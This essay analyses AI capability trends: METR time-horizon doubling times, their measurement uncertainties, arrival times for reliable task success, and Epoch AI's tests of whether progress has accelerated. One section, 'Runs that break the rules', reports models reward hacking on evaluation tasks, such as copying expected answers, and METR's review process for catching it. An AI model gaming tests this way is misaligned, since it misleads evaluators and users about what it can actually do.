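METR has published several doubling times for achievable task length, which differ in the years and tasks they cover. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. With the TH1.1 suite, METR found 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months across the old and new task suites.

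If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The last column of the next table gives the horizon after one year for a system that starts at 16 hours.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | 16 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (published March 2025) | about 7 months | 3.3 times | 52 hours |
| Since 2023 (January 2026) | 131 days | 6.9 times | 111 hours |
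| Since 2024 (January 2026) | 89 days | 17 times | 275 hours |
| Old and new suites (November 2026) | about 3.6 months | 10 times | 161 hours |

Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, the slowest estimate, a doubling every seven months, would put the achievable task length at rather more than a week's work after one year and roughly 170 hours after two. The November estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, would put it at about a month's work after one year and 1,600 hours after two. Kwa and colleagues defined a month of work as 167 hours and expected systems to reach it around mid-2029 if the seven-month trend held. From the May 2026 starting point, systems would reach it in spring 2028 at the seven-month rate and in spring 2027 at the 3.6-month rate.

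People often quote a doubling time without saying which period it covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's "original plot", but the plot of March 2025 showed seven. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a response to the January update, used a growth factor that corresponds to a doubling time of about 110 days, which falls between METR's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The 89-day figure is based on the shortest period, so a few unusual models can change it substantially.

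### What the new suite adds

By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated, because most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The November update introduced a new suite, TH2, with much longer tasks. Some are also more open-ended, and some call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. Estimating is reasonable because having three people each attempt a single 160-hour task would take 480 hours, almost a fifth of the time METR spent on timing for the whole original suite, and some of them would probably fail. The longer tasks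 let METR test models that were too capable for TH1.1 to measure, but the time horizons it calculates from them can be no more accurate than the lengths it assigns.

### Too few long tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first suite. The increase helped lower the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few to show where its ability ended, and its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the November rate. Lee reports that METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." An upper limit several times the estimate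 is a sign that the suite has too few tasks hard enough for the model.

However, the errors reflected in different models' intervals are correlated. If a suite contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, for example, every model's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the slope of the line more than any single point on it.

### Uncertain human times

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1 and used estimates for the other 26. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

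Errors in the estimates for the longest tasks distort the doubling time more when the trend covers a shorter period. Suppose a trend line covers three years with a doubling time of 3.6 months, which makes ten doublings. If the estimates for the longest tasks are twice too high, the last model's horizon is too, so only nine doublings took place and the true doubling time is four months. Over a single year, the same error reduces 3.3 doublings to 2.3, and the true doubling time is just over five months.

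ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined this problem by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The source is a pseudonymous forum post, and AI wrote almost all of its code, but the code is public and the doubling-time result agrees with Kwa and colleagues' argument about the slope.

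METR also discards failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. In the two sets that contain the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. People who fail have often found the task harder, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are for a typical worker. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, its length estimates for those tasks are too low, recent models have longer horizons than it reports, and growth has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

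The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which refits METR's data on the 228 tasks, finds that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a marked kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Models crossed that range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the change in pace over those years could come from the tasks rather than the models.

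### People who are new to the code

METR times people who are new to each project, as a new employee or freelancer would be, whereas a program's maintainers already know its code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors and maintainers fix a small set of issues in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

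The choice of people used to measure task length can also distort the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. The SWE-bench lengths are estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code, and they are too low, especially for the easiest fixes. This makes the older, weaker models look worse than they were, which makes the doubling time look shorter.

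In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current chart and FAQ, METR acknowledges that its task times probably overstate how long an expert familiar with the work would take. It recommends reading a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for someone with little or no prior context.

### Mostly software, and unusually tidy

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are contrived and METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR's tasks involve no other people or agents, few of them penalize mistakes, and a program can score them all.

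METR concedes most of this description but disputes how much follows from it. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. METR also reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. This evidence supports the growth rate fairly well but the absolute numbers only weakly. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison cannot show how fast models improve at work that only a person can judge. If the human testers were all too fast or too slow by the same factor, every task's length would change by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same.

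### Runs that break the rules

A model can score well without doing the task as intended, for example by finding and copying the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, then several people review those runs and correct the scores.

The treatment of rule-breaking runs made little difference for most of the series, but it dominated the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's June 2026 post on the model gave a horizon of about 11 hours with those runs counted as failures, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust. The gap is about 25-fold, or more than 16 months of progress at the November rate, because a strong model fails few tasks and its few failures on long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. An employer would normally want the stricter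 count, since software that passes a test by cheating is useless. But the stricter count can understate the model's ability, because a model that broke the rules on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

### Revised suites and revised curves

GPT-5 has had at least three published horizons, although the model itself did not change. METR gave 137 minutes in August 2025 and 214 minutes with TH1.1 in January 2026, and Lee put it at about three hours in an April 2026 article.

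Most of the rise to 214 minutes came from the new tasks, and some came from chance and the move to different testing software. The same change of task suite cut the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. Lower horizons for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the difference to a slightly different range of task difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing the tasks.

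In March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it had applied regularisation, a penalty that restrains the parameters of a fitted curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January values in the table above predate it. Two horizons used to calculate a growth rate should therefore come from the same suite and the same version of the fit.

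METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It says it has seen no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off.

### What a 16-hour horizon does not mean

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, not to how long an AI agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Separate small jobs are not added together. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one.

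The 50% success rate that defines a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's reliability varies widely from one task to another. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks fall into the reliable third can get much more from the model than the average suggests.

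Marcus made the reliability objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. He argued that the model had exceeded the suite's range only at an arbitrary 50% success rate, and that the same tasks left plenty of room to measure it at 80% and more at 95%. METR's reply to this kind of objection is that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and the result would be very sensitive to faulty ones. If errors make 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect system cannot score 99%. METR has not measured horizons at higher success rates, but it expects them to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

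The known gaps give a rough idea of how much shorter a 16-hour horizon is in daily work. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, it is about two hours 40 minutes to four hours. If an experienced insider is also 5 to 18 times faster than METR's testers, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take the insider about 9 to 48 minutes. The speed ratio comes from a handful of software fixes, so this range is more an illustration than an estimate.

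A steady discount delays a given level of ability without changing the growth rate. The two corrections together divide the horizon by 20 to 108, or 4.3 to 6.8 doublings. The delay would be 16 months to two years at 3.6 months per doubling, and two and a half to four years at seven months per doubling. The sceptics' discounts therefore matter much less if the recent pace is real and lasts, provided they do not grow as tasks get longer.

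## Work out how long one kind of task takes to arrive

For a firm that regularly does one kind of work, such as checking supplier contracts, a doubling time is less useful than the arrival time, which is how long AI takes to go from rarely succeeding at that work to succeeding reliably.

### How long benchmarks last

A simple way to estimate arrival times is to look at how long models take to master a benchmark, and recently they have not taken long. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in early September, on comparable harnesses. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-written questions, have climbed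 more slowly.

Older benchmarks lasted longer. The ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, began in 2010, and programs took about five years to match a person's error rate. François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019, and no model solved 98% of them until 2026.

The lifetimes of these tests are a poor guide to how fast abilities arrive. They are counted from publication, which may come long after models began to acquire the ability. Designers now make tests just too hard for current models, so even steady progress soon brings high scores. Developers also try to raise their models' scores on well-known tests, and the tests change. The 5% score on FrontierMath was on the original 50 problems, while the 97.6% was on a corrected set of 43, and correcting faulty answers can raise a score without any change in the models.

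Models can also score well on a test because it was in their training data. The best score on SWE-bench rose by 67.3 percentage points in a year, but Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models find the faulty file from the bug description far more often in the benchmark's own projects than in others. Contests with new problems are harder to memorise. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, after people had translated the problems into formal language and the computers had run for days. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points working in ordinary language within the human time limit, a large advance on one narrow kind of problem.

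### From a doubling time to an arrival time

METR's curves allow a better estimate because they cover tasks of many lengths, including ones that models already do easily. The calculation holds the length of the task fixed and lets the models improve. On a logistic curve, each doubling of the time horizon adds the same amount, b, to the log-odds of success on every task. If the 50% horizon is R times the 80% horizon, then

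b = 1.386 / log₂ R

because 1.386 is the difference in log-odds between 50% and 80%.

For Claude Mythos Preview, R is about 5.2, so the log-odds of success rise by b = 1.386 / 2.38 = 0.58 with each doubling of the horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a task the model completes half the time reaches 80% after 2.4 doublings, or about nine months. To go from 10% to 90%, the log-odds must rise from −2.2 to 2.2, which takes 4.39 / 0.58 = 7.5 doublings, or 27 months.

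METR's series can serve as a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025. A 16-hour task is four doublings longer, so the formula gives the model a 9% chance of completing one. Mythos Preview reached about 50% on such tasks 15 months later. By the same calculation, models would reach 90% in summer 2027.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a shallower curve, with an R of 10.7 and a b of 0.41. This b is the same slope as the β of 0.585 in the previous section, measured per doubling. At that slope, going from 50% to 80% takes 12 months, and going from 10% to 90% takes 39 months. The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times.

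| Doubling time of the horizon | 50% to 80%, R = 5.2 | 10% to 90%, R = 5.2 | 50% to 80%, R = 10.7 | 10% to 90%, R = 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 7 months | 22 months | 10 months | 32 months |
| 3.6 months | 9 months | 27 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| 7 months | 17 months | 53 months | 24 months | 76 months |

Even the fastest of these combinations takes almost two years to go from 10% to 90%. With the steeper curve, the horizon would have to double about every 1.6 months for that rise to take under a year.

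The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that all models have equally steep curves. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* gives some support to the second assumption. A statistical model with one slope for every AI predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures than one with a separate slope for each, so much of the difference in steepness between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 may be noise. METR's first interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. With the 80% horizon held at 27 minutes, R, the ratio of the two, could be anything from 4 to 47.

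The figure for Mythos Preview is also uncertain, because its 50% horizon of 16 hours is a lower bound. If that horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, R would be 10.4 and going from 10% to 90% would take more than three years.

The calculation also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. That assumption fails on the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* concludes that a model needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. There could be another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, at task lengths beyond those METR has tested.

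### One assignment and a whole kind of work

The arrival time describes an average over many tasks of the same length, and models can go from failing to succeeding at a single task much more suddenly. If each run's chance of success matched the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing results were therefore typical. The average rises slowly partly because models start succeeding at different tasks on different dates.

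Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which shortens the wait for anyone who needs several successes in a row. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which the horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, a curve as steep as Mythos Preview's would make it about seven times shorter. The extra wait for four successes is therefore between four and five months instead of ten.

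A firm that gives a system the same assignment every week may therefore see it go from useless to dependable with one new model, while for a law firm whose contracts all differ, the change will take closer to the two- or three-year average.

### Near-certain success

Some work, such as paying wages, needs a success rate of 99% or more, which METR cannot measure with its present tasks. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to estimate it. He assumed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure, or hazard, for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success is then

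p = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's length and h the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This pattern would arise if a task were a chain of steps and failing any step meant failing the whole task. With a 1% risk of failure at each step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the risk raises that to 138 steps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this mechanism to explain how a steady fall in the error rate per step could produce exponential growth in time horizons.

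The next table applies Ord's formula to a system with a 16-hour horizon. The last two columns show how much later the stricter horizon reaches a given length than the 50% horizon does.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 16 hours | Delay at a 7-month doubling | Delay at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 5 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
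| 90% | about 1/7 | 2.4 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 14 minutes | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1.4 minutes | 66 months | 34 months |

Each further nine of reliability takes another 3.3 doublings, which is almost two years at the slower pace and one year at the faster.

Ord has since dropped the assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the risk stays constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. This means agents do better on very long tasks than Ord had predicted and worse on short ones. With k at 0.6, going from 50% to 99% success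 therefore takes about ten doublings, or three years at the faster pace instead of 22 months.

The choice of curve matters less for reliability up to 90% than at 99%. A Weibull curve with k at 0.6 needs 7.4 doublings to go from 10% to 90%, almost the same as the logistic curve for Mythos Preview. But Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the logistic estimate, a difference of about 16 months at the faster pace, and that the data are not enough to determine which is right.

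The fits also do not prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. On average, an agent gets through the first hour 73% of the time, and 80% of those runs also get through the second. The risk is constant within each group, but the average risk falls because many runs on the harder tasks have already failed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proves that curves like METR's cannot rule it out. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's older data, they suggest that the risk does not fall for the five frontier models, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. The result for the newer suite depends on how METR obtained the human times.

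A buyer who needs 99% reliability should therefore test for it instead of calculating it from a 50% horizon. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the buyer needs about 300 runs without a failure on a representative sample of their own work.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

METR's tasks are mostly software. For a wider range of work, the best evidence on arrival times comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group MIT FutureTech. The paper contrasts two patterns of progress. In a crashing wave, AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, so each improvement takes a narrow band of tasks from almost certain failure to almost certain success. In a rising tide, the success rate depends little on task length, and each improvement raises it for all tasks together.

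The researchers had GPT-4 pick out the O*NET tasks on which it estimated a language model would save at least 10% of the time. They wrote up to two self-contained examples of each task, and five models from a pool of 41 answered each example in at most 700 words. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. A 7 means the answer is minimally sufficient and usable without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

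In the July 2026 version, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. The share that scored at least 7 ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. The table compares the July version with the preliminary version from March.

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | over 17,000 | over 60,000 |
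| Fall in log-odds when a task is ten times longer | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| The same fall, starting from 60% success | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Doubling time of achievable task length | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Time for the failure rate to halve | 2.4–3.2 years | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Projected success on most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

These projections are for minimally sufficient work and assume that progress continues at its recent pace, which Mertens and colleagues regard as an upper bound. For work better than an average employee's, they project 78–91% by 2030.

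The doubling time of 2.7 months is shorter than METR's, yet the failure rate takes over two years to halve. On a nearly flat curve, a small rise in success greatly shifts the point where the curve crosses 50%. Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to measure the change in success rates. The arrival-time formula also shows slow improvement. A slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is only 0.08 per doubling, so going from 50% to 80% takes 17 doublings, or nearly four years.

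When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's original data in the same way, they got a slope of 1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks only reduced it to 0.99. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length could flatten a curve, but the typical error would have to be an implausible 5.5-fold to explain the difference. They favour the explanation that METR's software tasks have definite right answers, while much office work can be done acceptably in many ways.

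The answer format may also have contributed. Even for a task that might take a person two weeks, the model wrote at most 700 words, and 84% of the answers were under 600. Mertens and colleagues take the short answers as a sign that the limit seldom mattered. They also mean that long tasks required little more output than short ones, which could make the long tasks look easier than the full work would be.

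### Testing both readings

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's finding as a jump from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding "in just a few years". That matches the calculation above, in which even a crashing wave takes two to three years to pass.

The rising tide account is harder to reconcile with the Remote Labor Index. In its July 2026 results, success did not fall as projects got longer, which matches the flat pattern that Mertens and colleagues describe. But the best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so similar success rates across task lengths do not guarantee a slow arrival.

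To compare the different results on one scale, the table converts each into an annual gain in log-odds. It also shows how long two steps in reliability would take at that rate.

| Evidence | Gain in log-odds per year | 50% to 80% | 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to September 2026 | 5.7 | 3 months | 9 months |
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 to November 2026 | 3.1 | 5 months | 17 months |
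| METR tasks, slope of Mythos Preview, 3.6-month doubling | 1.9 | 9 months | 27 months |
| METR tasks, slope of Opus 4.5, 3.6-month doubling | 1.4 | 12 months | 39 months |
| MIT FutureTech text tasks, July 2026 version | 0.36 | 46 months | 12 years |

The top two rows probably overstate the pace. FrontierMath has the problems common to all benchmark lifetimes, and its log-odds depend on a handful of problems at either end. The Remote Labor Index series mixes different setups and ends with a score published by the model's developer. The bottom row probably understates the pace for current systems, because the newest models in the MIT study date from the third quarter of 2025 and answered in text, without opening files or working in other software. The METR rows lie between these extremes but apply mainly to software.

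The MIT data still support one assumption behind the arrival times in the METR rows. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same log-odds at every task length.

In *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens told Murray that gradual progress gives workers, firms and governments time to adapt. How much time they have depends on which row of the table applies to their work. If AI now succeeds at a kind of task one time in ten, it would succeed half the time in about nine months at the pace of the Remote Labor Index, 14 months on the steeper METR curve and six years at the pace of the MIT study.

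## Test whether the pace itself has risen

All of these waiting times assume a constant pace, but the third part of the popular claim is that the pace has risen over the past few years. One way to test this on public data is to plot each record score against its date and compare the fit of one straight line with that of two lines that meet at a break, where the second can be steeper. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra parameters. The break should also appear with a different start date or a different measure. The scale for the scores has to be chosen before any of this, and that choice alone can determine whether the pace appears to have risen.

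### One series on three scales

The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in late October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% on 9 November 2026. DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026) dates the July update to 1 July, so the two intervals are about 8.0 and 4.3 months.

| Scale | October 2025 to July 2026 | July to November 2026 | Change in pace |
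|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points per month | 1.7 | 5.9 | 3.6 times as fast |
| Doubling time | 3.0 months | 3.1 months | almost none |
| Log-odds per month | 0.25 | 0.31 | about a quarter faster |

The same three scores can therefore be reported as either a nearly fourfold acceleration or a perfectly steady pace. If we use the July figure as first published, 16.1%, the rise in log-odds is a fifth.

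The trends in the first two rows cannot continue for long. At 5.9 points a month, the score would pass 100% in ten months, and at one doubling every 3.1 months, it would do so in four. Hinchcliffe likewise calls the three-month doubling a retrospective property of a bounded score. Log-odds are the best of the three measures here because they have no ceiling, but using them requires an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the projects. If many projects are about equally hard, a steadily improving system will begin to pass them at about the same time, and the pace will seem to rise even in log-odds.

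The remaining 25% rise depends on which dates are used. Fable 5 came out around 9 June, three weeks before its score was published, whereas Anthropic published Fable 5.2's score on launch day. If both models are dated by release, the intervals are 7.3 and 5.0 months. The log-odds then rise by 0.27 a month in the first interval and 0.26 in the second, so the acceleration disappears. The doubling time also lengthens from 2.7 to 3.6 months.

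It also depends on a few projects. Manus, the first leader, passed six of the 240. If it had passed four, the two rates in the table's last row would be nearly equal, and if it had passed nine, the second rate would be more than 1.5 times the first.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed ten projects by about mid-February, and adding its score shows when the pace changed. The log-odds rose by roughly 0.15 a month up to February, 0.33 from February to July, and 0.31 after that. A break test would put the change between February and July, when the evaluators switched to the harness with more tools, more time and a critic. The Center for AI Safety also ran the July models at a high reasoning-effort setting. The setup behind the November score is unknown, so the series can't show whether the models themselves were improving faster at the end of the year than at the start.

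### How Epoch AI builds its capabilities index

A longer series needs more than one benchmark, because a test hard enough for today's models would have given every model of 2022 a score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a way to join many benchmarks into one scale, and the research institute Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

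score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the S-shaped curve that METR also uses. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 2, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of σ(−0.8), or 31%, and GPT-5 σ(1.3), or 79%. In practice, Ho and colleagues know only the scores, 1,324 of them from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and use a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them.

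Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes reproduce the scores equally well. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling them all and halving every slope also changes nothing. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues fix it by giving WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, and a rise of 15 points a year is neither fast nor slow on its own. A user can only compare one difference with another, and so one yearly rise with another.

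One unit on the paper's version of the scale corresponds to about 24 ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on that version and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and this gap of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points.

Even the ratio of two slopes depends on the assumed S-curve. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon well (R² = 0.85), with each additional unit of capability multiplying the horizon by about 40. Epoch AI says that when the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. A straight line in ECI is therefore an exponential curve in hours, so a plot of hours will show acceleration throughout. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* avoids this by taking the logarithm of METR's horizons.

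The index shares the faults of the benchmarks in it. Ho and colleagues think their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Some of the scores come from outside sources that test different models in different harnesses, so a model can score higher just because its harness is better, as on the Remote Labor Index. Ho and colleagues also suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. That could inflate the latest models' scores by giving them too much credit for passing those tests.

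### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted two lines to the capabilities of the best models over time and found a break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as fast. They had set their threshold for detecting an acceleration at a doubling of the pace, so the result narrowly missed it.

Ho and colleagues also tested the alarm on artificial data. It usually caught a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but when they simulated steady progress, it went off 38% of the time on average and up to 54% in the worst conditions. Someone who gives an acceleration a 50% chance, and assumes the alarm catches every real one, should raise that estimate only to 1 / 1.38, or 72%, when it goes off. They describe the method as ad hoc and recommend it for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

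Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests for a change of pace using ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Of 149 models, 17 set a new record when they came out. Epoch tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two connected lines for each, and kept the date with the smallest squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The slopes from the paper, converted at 24 points per unit, are about 8.4 and 16.4. This agreement suggests the arithmetic is right but adds little evidence that the pace has risen, since both analyses use largely the same scores.

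Epoch used two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, to decide whether to fit two lines instead of one. Both scores fall as the fit improves and rise with each added parameter, so lower values are better.

| | One line | Two lines | Odds in favour of two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 | 13.5 to 1 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 | 5.7 to 1 |

The second line adds two adjustable numbers, its slope and the date of the break. The figures in the table imply that using two lines instead of one cuts the squared error by roughly 40%, which improves both AIC and BIC by about 9.2 before penalties. The penalty for each added number is 2 under AIC and 2.8 under BIC with 17 data points, so the model with the break scores better on both.

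These odds somewhat overstate the case for two lines, because a date picked as the best of 5,000 gives the fit more freedom than an ordinary adjustable number does. If the penalty for the date were tripled, two lines would still score better on AIC, but one line would score better on BIC. Epoch also repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled sets of record-setting models, and two lines scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. In a separate resampling of the whole dataset, the ratio of the slopes ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 and the break date from March 2023 to August 2024 (90% intervals). A rise in the pace is therefore likely, but its size and date are uncertain.

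The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the start date. The series opens with three models from the winter of 2021–22 that score between 104 and 110, with uncertainty intervals about 30 points wide, and then jumps to 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022. That jump makes the first trend line steep. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo two years later, the frontier gained under nine points, or about four a year, and the later pace is more than three times as fast as that. Part of the contrast comes from the eleven months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when the record rose by less than one point. Epoch reports that its conclusions hold without the data from before 2023. The finding that the pace rose holds up, but "twice as fast" is a rough estimate rather than a measured constant.

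METR's time horizons are a partly independent check, because they come from different tasks. Epoch ran the same procedure on them and found a 40% faster pace from October 2024. That change is smaller and later than the break in the ECI, but Ho and colleagues point out that METR's own estimate is a 1.75-fold rise, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four. At five ECI points per doubling, 8.3 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months, and 15.5 points a year to just under four.

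Epoch did not compare its two lines with a smooth curve. A break between two lines means that the pace rose once and has been steady since, while a smooth upward curve means that the pace is still rising. A later data insight from Epoch AI favours a break. The record has advanced in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Non-reasoning models advanced at 6 points a year. On this reading, the pace rose because the frontier switched to a family of models that was improving faster, and neither family was itself speeding up.

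### Whether the newest models leave the line

People who say in late 2026 that AI progress is accelerating usually mean that it is speeding up now, not that it sped up in spring 2024. That claim can be tested by checking whether recent models score above the trend line that began at the break. Epoch's scores and slopes put that line at about 129.4 on 8 April 2024, and we can extend it from there at 15.5 points a year.

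| Model | Date | ECI | Value on the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 154.3 | −0.3 |
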